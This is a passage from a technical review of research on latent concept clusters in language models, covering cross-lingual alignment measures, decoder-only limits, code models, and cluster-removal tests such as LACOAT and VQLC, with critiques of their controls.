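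A multilingual model could put the German and English words for colors in one cluster, or form a separate cluster of colors for each language. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) measured these two possibilities separately in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*. They studied multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They ran parallel texts in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic through the models and used K-means to form 600 clusters per layer.

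Their measure CALIGN shows how often clusters in two languages correspond. The team clustered each language by itself and built a translation dictionary from the parallel texts. A German word counts as matched if any of its ten most likely translations is in the English cluster. The German cluster aligns with the English one if

matched words / distinct words in the German cluster ≥ 0.8

CALIGN is the percentage of German clusters that align with some English cluster. For example, a German cluster of ten color words aligns with an English cluster that contains translations of eight of them, as long as the clusters' sizes differ by no more than 40%. The size limit stops a small cluster from matching a huge one that happens to contain its translations.

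Chance probably explains few of these matches. If a word's ten translations were in ten random clusters, a given English cluster would contain one of them about 1.7% of the time (10/600). Clusters must have more than five distinct words, so at least five words would have to match. Chance matches are more likely when a word's occurrences fall in several clusters, but they should still be rare.

COLAP measures how often clusters mix languages. The team clustered all the languages' sentences together and counted the clusters in which at least two languages each supply 30% or more of the words. A cluster of 12 German and 8 English words counts, but one with 15 and 5 does not. The words needn't be translations of each other; one mixed cluster in mT5 contains German and English words that share the letters "olog".

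In all three models, CALIGN rose with depth, often dipping at the end. In the lower layers, many clusters group words by spelling, such as English words ending in "-ly" and German words ending in "-lich", and these clusters differ between languages. By layer 12, both languages have a cluster of colors. The highest CALIGN for German and English was 42%, in a multilingual BERT fine-tuned to label the names of people, places and organizations. Before fine-tuning, mT5 reached about 20% in its encoder and less than 3% in its decoder.

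COLAP was about 80% for French and English at its peak in mT5's decoder, and about 25% for Arabic and English. Mousi and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the languages are related. But German overlapped with English less than French did, even though it is more closely related to English, and they suggest that word order may be responsible. Shared spelling seems a simpler explanation, because English has borrowed many words from French, and a word such as "table" starts from the same static vector in both languages. Repeating the count without words spelled alike would show how much of the overlap remains.

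Fine-tuning mT5 to translate raised CALIGN but reduced COLAP in the decoder to below 20%, and to below 5% in its final layers. A translation decoder has to produce words in one language, so keeping languages separate is useful for the task. In multilingual BERT, overlap stayed high after fine-tuning to recognize names, a task in which German and English place names get the same label.

### Whether shared clusters help with new languages

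The team also fine-tuned mT5 on French and English only. CALIGN still rose for German and English, and the model could translate German to some extent. It scored 19 to 28 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 36 to 40 for a model fine-tuned on German. Similarly, multilingual BERT, trained to label names in German and English text, scored an F1 of 78 in French and 68 in Spanish.

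Mousi and colleagues suggest that the shared clusters make this transfer possible, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Their comparison with the original models adds little evidence, because nobody had trained those models to translate or label names in any language. The original models scored close to zero, so almost any fine-tuning would have helped. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) still describes the link between alignment and transfer as insufficiently explained.

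Some of the correspondence may not depend on multilingual training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models each trained on a single language. For every pair of models, the vectors corresponded better than shuffled controls, and a rotation could recover one model's vectors from the other's. People use different languages to describe much the same world, which may be enough to give separate models a similar arrangement of words.

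Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, looked for such rotations within single models, including Llama-2. They learned a rotation from 3,000 WordNet nouns and tested it on 1,397 others. With Llama-2-13B, the nearest English vector was correct for 63% of abstract French nouns but only 2% of abstract Thai nouns. With Aya-101, a model built for 101 languages, the figure for Thai was 33%.

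They also conclude that all the languages can be aligned almost equally well, but they base this on rotations fitted using the test words. Llama-2-13B's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, more than the 4,397 nouns in the dataset, so a rotation can fit many pairs that don't correspond. The results on nouns left out of the fitting are better evidence, and they differ greatly between languages.

### Swapping vectors between translation prompts

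To find out whether a model uses shared concepts, researchers have to change its vectors. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, did this with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small decoder-only model trained mainly on European languages. One of their examples works as follows:

1. The model receives prompts to translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian.
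2. The researchers save the vectors at the last token of that word, from an intermediate layer upwards, and average them over the language pairs.
3. They ask the model to translate "seelik", Estonian for "skirt", into French, but replace its vectors with the averages for "mill".
4. If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", the average has changed the concept without changing the output language.

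The team tested 256 pairs of nouns on 26 versions of the model saved during training. For most language pairs, the swapped vectors produced the right word at least as often as the model did when it translated that word normally. This was already true early in training. The results are good evidence that the model uses representations that work across languages. But vectors from a task of copying English words worked almost as well as the averages, so these representations could be centered on English rather than neutral between languages.

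Better translation accounts for only some of the apparent improvement. The model could translate the French word "avocat" as "avocado" when the dataset's answer was "attorney". The swap shifted the answer to "attorney", because averaging over many languages keeps the sense their words share. The swap also stopped the model from copying the French word "tour" instead of translating it as "tower".

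The averages in this experiment resemble centroids, but each represents a single noun. The centroid of a cluster of colors would probably be too general to make a model produce "red". The results therefore support the idea of shared concepts more than they support any particular set of clusters. The main experiment also covers only nouns and one small model, though the team's other tests, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, support the same conclusion.

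Larger models can require a further control. Specht and colleagues found that near the top layer of Qwen3-32B, their measure of concepts shared between languages was about as high after shuffling as before, which indicates that some concepts are active all the time. They therefore subtract the shuffled score.

### What a left-to-right model cannot know

Llama, Qwen and most other current models that generate text are decoder-only. They compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, without using any that come after. This limits which clusters can form, however good the model is.

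BERT has clusters for percentages and for sums of money. In a decoder-only model, the vector for a number can depend only on the number itself and the text before it. In "$30 million", the model has already read the dollar sign when it reaches "30", so it could group the number with other sums of money. In "30 percent", the word "percent" comes after the number, so the vector for "30" can reflect a percentage only if earlier words hint at one, as "unemployment fell by" does. The model can still represent the percentage, but only at the token "percent" or later.

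A decoder-only model computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. If two texts begin with "Apple", the word's vector is therefore identical in both at every layer, even if one is about fruit and the other about computers. BERT can use the rest of each sentence to separate them. When clustering a decoder-only model's vectors, it helps to feed the model whole passages instead of single sentences, and to avoid sampling many words from the beginning.

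The training objective may matter too. A decoder-only model learns to predict the next token, so its upper layers may group words partly by what is likely to follow them. "San" and "Los" might end up together because the rest of a city name often follows each. Labels that describe the current word would then fit these clusters less well, even if the clusters were coherent.

A model can organize grammar despite these limits. *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?* (2023) compares how word classes and grammatical relations are arranged in different languages, using a prototype vector for each category. In both multilingual BERT and LLaMA, the arrangements matched significantly better than random baselines for almost all language pairs. To isolate the effect of left-to-right reading, researchers would need to cluster representations from an encoder and a decoder trained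 on the same text.

### The Llama-2 trial

Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from Llama-2-7B and its chat version at layers 0, 3, 10, 20 and 32, and compared the clusters with parts of speech. Unlike their BERT models, neither version had been fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The chat version's clusters matched parts of speech less well than the base version's in the early layers and slightly better in the later layers, but the difference was small.

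At layer 20 of the original Llama-2 model, 27.5% of clusters aligned with a part of speech at a 95% threshold. When the same group applied Ward clustering to film reviews, pre-trained BERT reached at most 23% in any layer. These results give no sign that left-to-right processing or a larger model makes part-of-speech clusters disappear. They also don't show that Llama-2 is better organized than BERT, because the text and clustering algorithm differ.

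The team then repeated the layer 20 analysis without words that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times.

| Data | Aligned clusters | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 27.5% | 55.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare and very common words removed | 22.2% | 28.9% | 0.25 |

The coverage figures correspond to 25 and 13 parts of speech out of 45, so filtering eliminated nearly half of the covered categories. Hawasly and colleagues present this as evidence that more data helps. However, the filter changed which words were left as well as halving the data. In BERT, using nearly four times as much data raised coverage by about 16 points, while halving the data here lowered it by 27, so the choice of words probably caused much of the loss. Removing a random half of the words would have separated the two effects.

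The trial covers five layers of one small model family and a single type of category. It usefully demonstrates that K-means can handle such models, but it doesn't show whether Llama-2 has clusters as specific as the ones for ice hockey teams or German surnames in BERT.

### Comparing clusters with human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compared K-means clusters with categories from psychology experiments, covers far more models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Chen Shani's team used 1,049 items from 1970s experiments in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category. People rated a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a bat.

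In English, how well the clusters matched these categories didn't depend consistently on model size. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, matched or outperformed models a hundred times larger. The team also machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Larger models did better in those languages, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of non-English text in training.

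The models matched people's judgments of typicality much less well. The team measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. With static vectors, BERT reached 0.38, while most decoder-only models were below 0.15. The contextual layers that separated the categories best did even worse than the static vectors.

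Left-to-right reading can't explain the gap in static vectors, since these don't depend on context. It probably also matters little for the contextual vectors, because the prompt was "This is a robin." and the words that give context come first. Differences in training objective are a more likely cause, as the team suggests, but the study includes few encoders, and they differ from the decoders in other ways too. A probe might still recover typicality from the vectors despite these low correlations.

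The study's most striking claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. It scores a set of clusters C for the items X as

L = complexity + β × distortion

with β set to 1. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and its cluster's centroid. Complexity is the number of bits of information that a cluster gives about which item it contains:

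complexity = log₂ |X| − (1/|X|) × sum of |c| log₂ |c| over all clusters c

For eight items in two clusters of four, the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It falls to 0 if all eight are in one cluster and rises to 3 if each item has its own cluster. Using fewer clusters lowers the complexity but usually raises the distortion. A low L means a good compromise between the two.

The models' clusters scored lower on L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The team concludes that models favor compression, while human categories preserve more nuance. But K-means is designed to minimize distortion in a model's vectors, and the distortion of the human categories also has to be calculated from those vectors, because the human ratings don't include any. K-means clusters should therefore score lower whatever people's concepts are like. The team also found no correlation between L and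 performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a low score doesn't seem to indicate a more capable model.

Across 57 versions of OLMo-7B saved during training, agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23. The layer where a concept is clearest can therefore depend on how long a model has trained, even if its design stays the same.

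### Clusters in program code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, by Arushi Sharma and colleagues, applies the procedure to CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. CodeBERT is an encoder, while DeepSeek-Coder is decoder-only and trained to follow instructions. The team used programs from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems, and made 350 K-means clusters per layer. They removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as "int" and the semicolon, because they had produced huge, uninformative clusters.

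Some clusters group variable names that end in "1", and others contain comparison operators or mathematical functions such as "abs", "max" and "floor". Spelling patterns were most common in the lower layers, as in BERT. Syntactic matches were highest in the early and middle layers and then leveled off or declined, most sharply in UniXCoder. BERT's part-of-speech clusters peaked later, possibly because the spelling of a code token often determines its syntactic role, so a model of code needs less context to work it out.

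The table gives results for the last layers at a 90% threshold. Coverage after training on language classification isn't comparable with the rest, because the tags in that case come from six programming languages.

| Model | Training | Clusters with a syntactic match | Coverage of tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Pre-trained | 94% | 50% |
| CodeBERT | Syntactic labelling | 97% | 76% |
| CodeBERT | Compile-error detection | 87% | 35% |
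| CodeBERT | Language classification | 84% | 13% |
| UniXCoder | Pre-trained | 27% | 7% |
| UniXCoder | Syntactic labelling | 98% | 67% |
| UniXCoder | Compile-error detection | 71% | 28% |
| UniXCoder | Language classification | 65% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Pre-trained | 78% | 28% |

CodeBERT's 94% is far above any score in the studies of English. Programs contain many different names chosen by programmers, and a broad tag such as "identifier" fits most of them, so some matches will occur by chance. UniXCoder's 27% on the same kind of data suggests that chance alone can't explain CodeBERT's score.

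Fine-tuning on the less syntactic tasks slightly reduced syntactic matches in CodeBERT but more than doubled them in UniXCoder, so the team's conclusion that these tasks slightly reduce matches holds only for CodeBERT. The effect of fine-tuning evidently depends on how the model's last layer was organized beforehand. Training on syntactic labels increased the matches in both models, which agrees with the results for BERT.

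The researchers also tested whether clusters survive edits to the code, such as renaming variables. They paired each cluster with its best counterpart after the edit and calculated the share of tokens the two have in common:

sensitivity = 1 − average of (shared tokens / all tokens in either cluster)

They report an average of 0.288, where 0 means nothing changed, but this includes three comparisons with fine-tuned models. Two of those comparisons scored exactly 0, which is hard to believe because fine-tuning changed the number of syntactic matches. The average for the 11 kinds of edit alone is 0.312. Shuffling the order of statements had the largest effect, at 0.469, but it can also change what a program does. Running K-means again on unedited code would show how much of the sensitivity comes from the algorithm itself.

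### Labels for code and explanations of predictions

Computer science students labelled 500 clusters by hand, and the team compared their labels with GPT-4o's. An early prompt without the surrounding code led GPT-4o to call "<" an opening bracket where the symbol was restricting a data type. A later prompt included lines of code, worked examples and instructions for common mistakes, and 95.8% of the labels GPT-4o produced with it were acceptable. GPT-4o's tags for meaning were better than the students' in 83.2% of cases, and its syntactic labels were better in 38.4%. The students' labels weren't better in all the remaining syntactic cases, because some were ties.

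These percentages come from one expert's judgments. The team had also refined the prompt by studying GPT-4o's errors, so the scores will be too high if they tested it on the same clusters. The gap between the scores for meaning and syntax is still informative, because ChatGPT similarly tended to label BERT's clusters by topic rather than grammar.

The team then used the clusters to explain why CodeBERT assigned a program to a particular language. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction, and kept the top tokens that together account for half of the total contribution. A logistic regression classifier assigned each of these tokens to a cluster, and a language model described the connection between the token and its cluster. If "<" is important, for example, its cluster can show whether CodeBERT grouped it with comparison operators or with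 the marker that opens a block of PHP code.

Three researchers judged that the token alone was enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. In the remaining cases, almost 40%, the token was not enough and the cluster did not help. Agreement was moderate, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.52 and 0.58. The judges could see the predicted language and a written explanation, which may have made the clusters seem more helpful. Showing some judges a random cluster with an equally fluent explanation would have tested this. The study measures whether people find an explanation useful, not whether CodeBERT relied on the cluster.

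### What carries over from BERT

Spelling shapes many clusters in the lower layers of BERT, mT5 and CodeBERT, and this is the best-supported result across these models. Fine-tuning also reorganizes the upper layers around the task in multilingual models and models of code, although in UniXCoder this did not reduce syntactic matches. But the depth at which grammar is most visible differs between English and code, and the OLMo results suggest that the layer where a concept is clearest can move during training.

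There is much less evidence on large models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* includes models with up to 72 billion parameters, but tests them on just over a thousand items, each placed in the same fixed sentence. The Llama-2 trial uses running text, but only on models with 7 billion parameters. None of these studies had people read a random sample of clusters from a large decoder-only model, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT, so the BERT finding that 87% of clusters are meaningful may not apply to such models. The method needs a model's internal vectors, which outside researchers can't get for the leading commercial models, so *From Tokens to Thoughts* left out GPT-5 and Claude.

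## Testing whether the model uses the clusters

To test whether a model uses its clusters, researchers have to link the clusters to particular predictions, alter the model's vectors, and check whether the predictions change. Yu and colleagues did this for text classifiers with their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT).

### Following one prediction

LACOAT explains one prediction at a time. In one of the published examples, a copy of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews wrongly judged a negative sentence containing the phrase "laughing stock" to be positive. The explanation took four steps:

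1. Yu and colleagues ran the training reviews through BERT and sorted each layer's vectors, including those of the [CLS] tokens, into 400 Ward clusters.
2. They used integrated gradients to find the top tokens that together account for half of the total contribution to the prediction. This technique starts from an input of zeros, moves to the real input in 500 small steps, and adds up how much each token changes the model's score along the way. For film reviews, the top token in the last layer is [CLS].
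3. A logistic regression classifier, trained on the clustered vectors, assigned the sentence's [CLS] vector to a cluster. The sentences in this cluster were mixed. One film "manages to charm", while another "never quite lives up to its promise".
4. ChatGPT received the sentence along with others from the cluster and had to describe the most prominent relation between them. It answered that there was no clear one.

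Yu and colleagues took the mixed cluster as a sign that the prediction might be wrong. When they replaced "laughing" with "kidding", BERT correctly classified the sentence as negative. The sentence also moved to a new cluster, and ChatGPT described the sentences in that cluster as criticism.

The prompt left out the label BERT had predicted. When the team included it, ChatGPT wrote an explanation connecting the label to the cluster, whether or not the label was correct.

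The same steps work for any layer. For one negative review, the cluster for RoBERTa's most influential token at layer 0 contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favorable and unfavorable. At layer 6 the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it contained whole sentences similar to the review.

### How useful people found the clusters

Four annotators rated the explanations. The paper's main text gives 50 test cases and its appendix gives 100, but the published answers add up to 50. The table shows how many cases received the favorable answer from most annotators.

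| Question | All 50 cases | 28 correct predictions | 22 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| Does the cluster help explain the prediction? | 44 | 27 | 17 |
| Does ChatGPT's text help explain the prediction? | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | 23 | 17 | 6 |

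The clusters were much more useful than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. The descriptions helped with only one of the wrong predictions, mostly because ChatGPT answered that there was no relation. A careful reader could take that answer as a sign of an error, but most annotators didn't find it helpful.

The ratings for the clusters are probably too high, because the annotators knew the prediction and almost any cluster of favorable reviews would seem to explain a positive one. Yu and colleagues could have measured this effect by sometimes showing a random cluster from the same class. Agreement between annotators was also modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 for the first question and 0.41 for the second.

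The annotators also compared LACOAT's explanations with lists of influential words and with explanations from Cockatiel, a concept-based method. LACOAT ranked first or tied for first on 89% of the samples, but annotators saw three layers for LACOAT and only one for each of the others.

### How often the classifier finds the right cluster

An explanation depends on assigning a new vector to the right cluster. Yu and colleagues tested this step by training the logistic regression classifier on 90% of the clustered vectors and using it to assign the other 10%. The table gives the percentage it assigned correctly, and the last column gives the percentage for which the right cluster was among its top five predictions.

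| Model and task | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 100 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 84.2 | 99.1 |
| BERT, film reviews | 100 | 97.2 | 83.1 | 68.2 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 99.95 | 98.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 95.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, film reviews | 100 | 99.1 | 89.1 | 55.3 | 91.7 |

The near-perfect scores in the lowest layers mean little because occurrences of the same word have almost the same vector there. Up to 20 occurrences of each word are divided between the training and test sets, so the classifier only has to recognize words it has already seen. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline in scores to vectors lying close together in the upper layers. The high top-five scores support this explanation, because when the classifier's top prediction is wrong, the right cluster is usually among its next four.

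Many of these near misses probably fall in a cluster of the same class, so they have little effect on a claim that the model represented the review as negative. They matter more for the explanation, because it shows readers particular words or sentences, and nearly a third of BERT's last-layer vectors go to the wrong cluster.

Llama-2's results show that a high score can be misleading. The team gave Llama-2's chat version a prompt for each review and used the vector of the prompt's last token. The classifier was right 97.6% of the time at layer 0, 19.9% at layer 4 and 66.5% at layer 32. Every prompt probably ends in the same token, so all the layer 0 vectors would be identical. This fits the cluster counts at layer 0, where 399 of the 400 clusters contain a single class and one is mixed. Those counts would arise if 399 clusters held one review each and the last held all the others. A classifier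 that always chose the large cluster would then be right about 97% of the time.

### Subtracting a cluster from the prediction

The removal test goes further than an explanation because it changes the vector from which the model makes its prediction. For each test example, Yu and colleagues found the cluster of the most influential token in RoBERTa's last layer. They then subtracted its centroid μ from the [CLS] vector x:

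x′ = x − μ

RoBERTa's final classifier made a new prediction from x′. For comparison, the team subtracted five random vectors of the same length as μ, one at a time, and averaged the results.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the centroid | Predictions changed by the centroid | Predictions changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
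| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the clusters play a crucial role in RoBERTa's decisions. The effect on film reviews and toxicity is large, but it might arise simply because subtracting the centroid leaves very little of the [CLS] vector. A vector near the middle of a tight cluster almost equals the centroid, and with so little left after the subtraction, the final classifier might give nearly the same answer for every input. If two classes are equally common, one fixed answer changes about half of the predictions and lowers accuracy to about 50%, which is close to what happened.

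Counting the predictions that changed in each direction would test this, since a fixed answer can change them in only one direction. The paper doesn't give those counts. MNLI doesn't fit the explanation, because a fixed answer among three equally common classes would change about two-thirds of the predictions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information relevant to MNLI is spread over several concepts, so removing one leaves the others in place.

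The test also covers only what the final classifier uses, because the team subtracts the centroid after all 12 layers have finished. To learn whether the layers themselves use a concept, researchers would have to remove it at an earlier layer and let the rest of the model run.

### Why a random vector is easy to beat

A random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. In d dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for RoBERTa's 768. If a centroid had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction that separates positive from negative reviews, subtracting it would shift a vector along that direction about 14 times as far as subtracting a typical random vector of the same length.

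*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction reduced the measured separation for that concept by 66.3% on average across 472 concept–model pairs. Removing a random direction reduced it by only about 1/d, the amount expected by chance, where d is the model's number of dimensions. For a model with 768 dimensions, that would be 0.13%.

Removing a random direction can still change what a model writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one from all 80 layers of a language model. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behavior under study stayed almost as common as before. Small changes can build up when a model writes a long answer, but not when a classifier reads one vector once.

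Random directions remain a common control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, compares its abstention direction with random directions whose cosine similarity to it is about 0 ± 0.02. This control can rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would have the same effect, but it can't distinguish between two meaningful directions.

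This is a serious gap for LACOAT because most of its clusters also contain information about the predicted class. In RoBERTa's last layer, 254 of the 400 film-review clusters are at least 90% negative, 126 are at least 90% positive, and only 20 are mixed. The centroid of a cluster of complaints about dull plots therefore points partly in a direction shared by negative reviews in general. Subtracting that centroid could change the prediction even if RoBERTa didn't use the distinction between dull plots and bad acting.

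Class direction can't be the full explanation either. On MNLI, 82% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters belong mostly to one class, but subtracting a centroid changed only 9% of the predictions.

### What a matched control would look like

A better control would replace the assigned cluster with another that differs only in its specific content. For a negative review, a researcher could do the following:

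1. Choose another negative cluster of about the same size.
2. Make sure its centroid has about the same length as the original one and about the same cosine similarity to the review's [CLS] vector.
3. Subtract this centroid instead, and compare how many predictions change.

If the substitute changed nearly as many predictions, the test would show only that RoBERTa uses information about the class. Far fewer changes would be good evidence that the particular cluster matters. A simpler substitute is the average of randomly chosen [CLS] vectors from negative reviews, which carries information about the class but no narrower theme.

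Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a partial version, in which the researchers also removed a direction that had failed their earlier check. A rejected direction is a stricter control than a random one because it comes from real data, but it isn't matched to the successful direction in other respects.

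The closest test for discovered concepts is in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, which uses the vectors of a codebook instead of cluster centroids. The team removed a concept vector v from a sentence's vector x by projection:

x′ = x − (x · v / ‖v‖²) v

Projection removes the part of x that lies along v, so the length of v does not affect the result. The researchers first removed the codebook vector assigned to the most influential token, then tried other vectors from the same codebook. The table gives accuracy in percent.

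| Model and task | Original | Random direction removed | Another codebook vector removed | Assigned vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 81.9 | 62.0 | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8 | 68.8 | 28.6 | 9.9 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 53.1 |
| BERT, toxicity | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 73.7 |
| BERT, news topics | 74.6 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
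| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83.1 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, news topics | 88.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

The assigned vector lowered accuracy more than the alternatives did in eight of the nine settings, which is better evidence than a comparison with random directions alone. But the alternatives often lowered accuracy a lot too. For Qwen, their drop was 64% as large as the assigned vector's on film reviews, 72% as large on toxicity, and larger on news topics. Random directions had almost no effect on Qwen, so a comparison with them alone would have made the concepts look much more specific than they are.

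Even this control is too easy to beat, because the team deliberately favored codebook vectors far from the assigned one and didn't match them by class. Closer vectors from the same class would probably have done more damage.

The accuracies come from a separate probe that the researchers trained on the sentence vectors, so they don't show whether the language model's own predictions would change. RoBERTa's 5.9% on film reviews is also far too low to result from lost information alone, which should leave a two-class probe at about 50%. The probe is nearly always wrong, so the vectors must still distinguish the classes.

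Projection can reverse a prediction. Suppose the first number in each vector is a part that all vectors share, and the second is positive for positive reviews and negative for negative ones. Removing the direction of the concept vector (10, 3) from the sentence vector (10, 1) leaves about (0.6, −1.8), so a positive review now looks negative. Likewise, removing the direction of (10, −3) from (10, −1) makes a negative review look positive. This happens whenever the concept vector is more strongly tied to the class than the sentence vector is, and it may have happened in RoBERTa.

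### Learning the groups with a codebook

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* replaces LACOAT's Ward clustering with a codebook. The method, VQLC, trains a small network on vectors from a language model that itself stays unchanged:

1. An encoder transforms a contextual representation h into a new vector z.
2. The method assigns z to the nearest of 400 codebook vectors, measured by squared Euclidean distance.
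3. A decoder tries to reconstruct h from that codebook vector alone.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 × ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction and e is the nearest codebook vector. The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second keeps z close to its codebook vector. Meanwhile, each codebook vector moves towards a running average of the encoded vectors assigned to it. If one goes unused for 100 training steps, the method can move it to a place where the current codebook fits badly. After training, the average of the encoded vectors in each group becomes the concept vector.

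VQLC is closer to K-means than it looks. The decoder's only input is e, so it produces the same ĥ for every token in a group, and the best ĥ is the average of the group's original vectors. For any given grouping, the lowest possible reconstruction loss is therefore the total squared distance to the centroids, which K-means minimizes. The two methods can still find different groups, because VQLC measures distance in its learned space, includes the second term in its loss and starts from different points.

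The main advantage of VQLC is its low memory use. With 500,000 vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, it needed 2.5 GB and about 9 minutes, while K-means needed 17.5 GB and about 7 minutes. Ward clustering needed far more memory, 229 GB for only 200,000 vectors. That figure is for ordinary memory and the other two are for graphics memory, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. VQLC saves memory by processing the vectors in small batches. K-means also has a small-batch version, which would probably remove most of its disadvantage.

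### Where VQLC won and lost

The researchers removed each method's concept vectors by projection and measured the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction. Each cell gives the results for VQLC, K-means and Ward clustering, in that order.

| Model | News topics | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.749 / 0.504 / 0.748 | 0.495 / 0.508 / 0.502 | 0.479 / 0.482 / 0.480 |
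| RoBERTa | 0.726 / 0.718 / 0.722 | 0.493 / 0.499 / 0.484 | 0.466 / 0.483 / 0.481 |
| Llama-2 | 0.028 / 0.010 / 0.026 | 0.060 / 0.023 / 0.041 | 0.123 / 0.050 / 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.195 / 0.203 / 0.196 | 0.090 / 0.063 / 0.063 | 0.168 / 0.157 / 0.167 |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the 12 settings and K-means in the other five. Most of the differences are tiny, and about two-thirds of VQLC's average lead over K-means comes from BERT on news topics. The results are more consistent for Llama-2, where VQLC had the largest effect on all three tasks.

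The starting point of the codebook can matter more than the choice of method. VQLC normally begins with codebook vectors spread as far apart as possible. Starting from random vectors instead raised the effect for Qwen on news topics from 0.195 to 0.226, well above the result for either clustering method. The random start was worse in the other three settings tested.

The study includes no random or matched control, so the table compares the methods but doesn't show how much of each effect depends on the particular concept. Also, VQLC's concept vectors are averages of encoded vectors, but the researchers remove them from the model's original vectors. The encoder's design should keep the two spaces similar, but a direction in one may not represent quite the same thing in the other.

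The three language-model judges (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) ranked the methods on 50 predictions per setting, and VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings. Ward clustering ranked above it for RoBERTa on news topics and for Llama-2 on film reviews and toxicity, and K-means ranked above it for Llama-2 on news topics. The judges preferred another method in all three settings where removing VQLC's concepts from Llama-2 had the largest effect. They agreed poorly with each other on one of these, news topics.

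The two measures need not agree, because a judge assesses whether a few words or sentences fit the prediction, while the removal test measures the effect of removing a direction. The published prompt also has a field for each method's name, so the judges could have known which method produced which explanation unless the researchers used neutral labels.

### A codebook between two layers

The 2025 cross-layer study uses a codebook to connect two layers. For BERT and RoBERTa, an encoder assigns each vector from layer 8 to one of 400 codebook vectors, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the vectors of layer 12. The aim is to find concepts that help produce the later layer, instead of describing one layer by itself. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codebook vectors, favoring the closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used.

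The decoder is a six-layer transformer that also receives the layer 8 vectors directly, so it can reconstruct layer 12 partly without the codebook. This weakens the claim that the codebook summarizes what happens between the layers. The researchers argue that the direct connection frees the codebook to represent higher-level concepts. When they removed it, the concepts had less effect on accuracy in seven of nine settings.

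The study gives formulas for the method's compute requirements but reports no measured time or memory. Part of the decoder's computation grows with the square of the text's length, so the method probably needs more compute than VQLC.

In the removal test, the cross-layer codebook reduced the probe's accuracy most in five of 12 settings. Ward clustering did best in three, a single-layer codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. The headline result is a 93.2% relative drop in accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews, but the single-layer codebook caused a 92.8% drop there, so connecting the layers added almost nothing. Connecting them helped much more for RoBERTa on toxicity, where the cross-layer codebook caused a 32.8% drop and the single-layer codebook 1.1%, although Ward clustering caused a larger drop of 38.3%. The cross-layer codebook was not the best method on any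 task with Llama-2.

Four language models judged the concepts on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). The cross-layer codebook averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the sparse autoencoder 1.80 and Ward clustering 1.68, all below fair. The judges agreed only weakly on film reviews and news topics.

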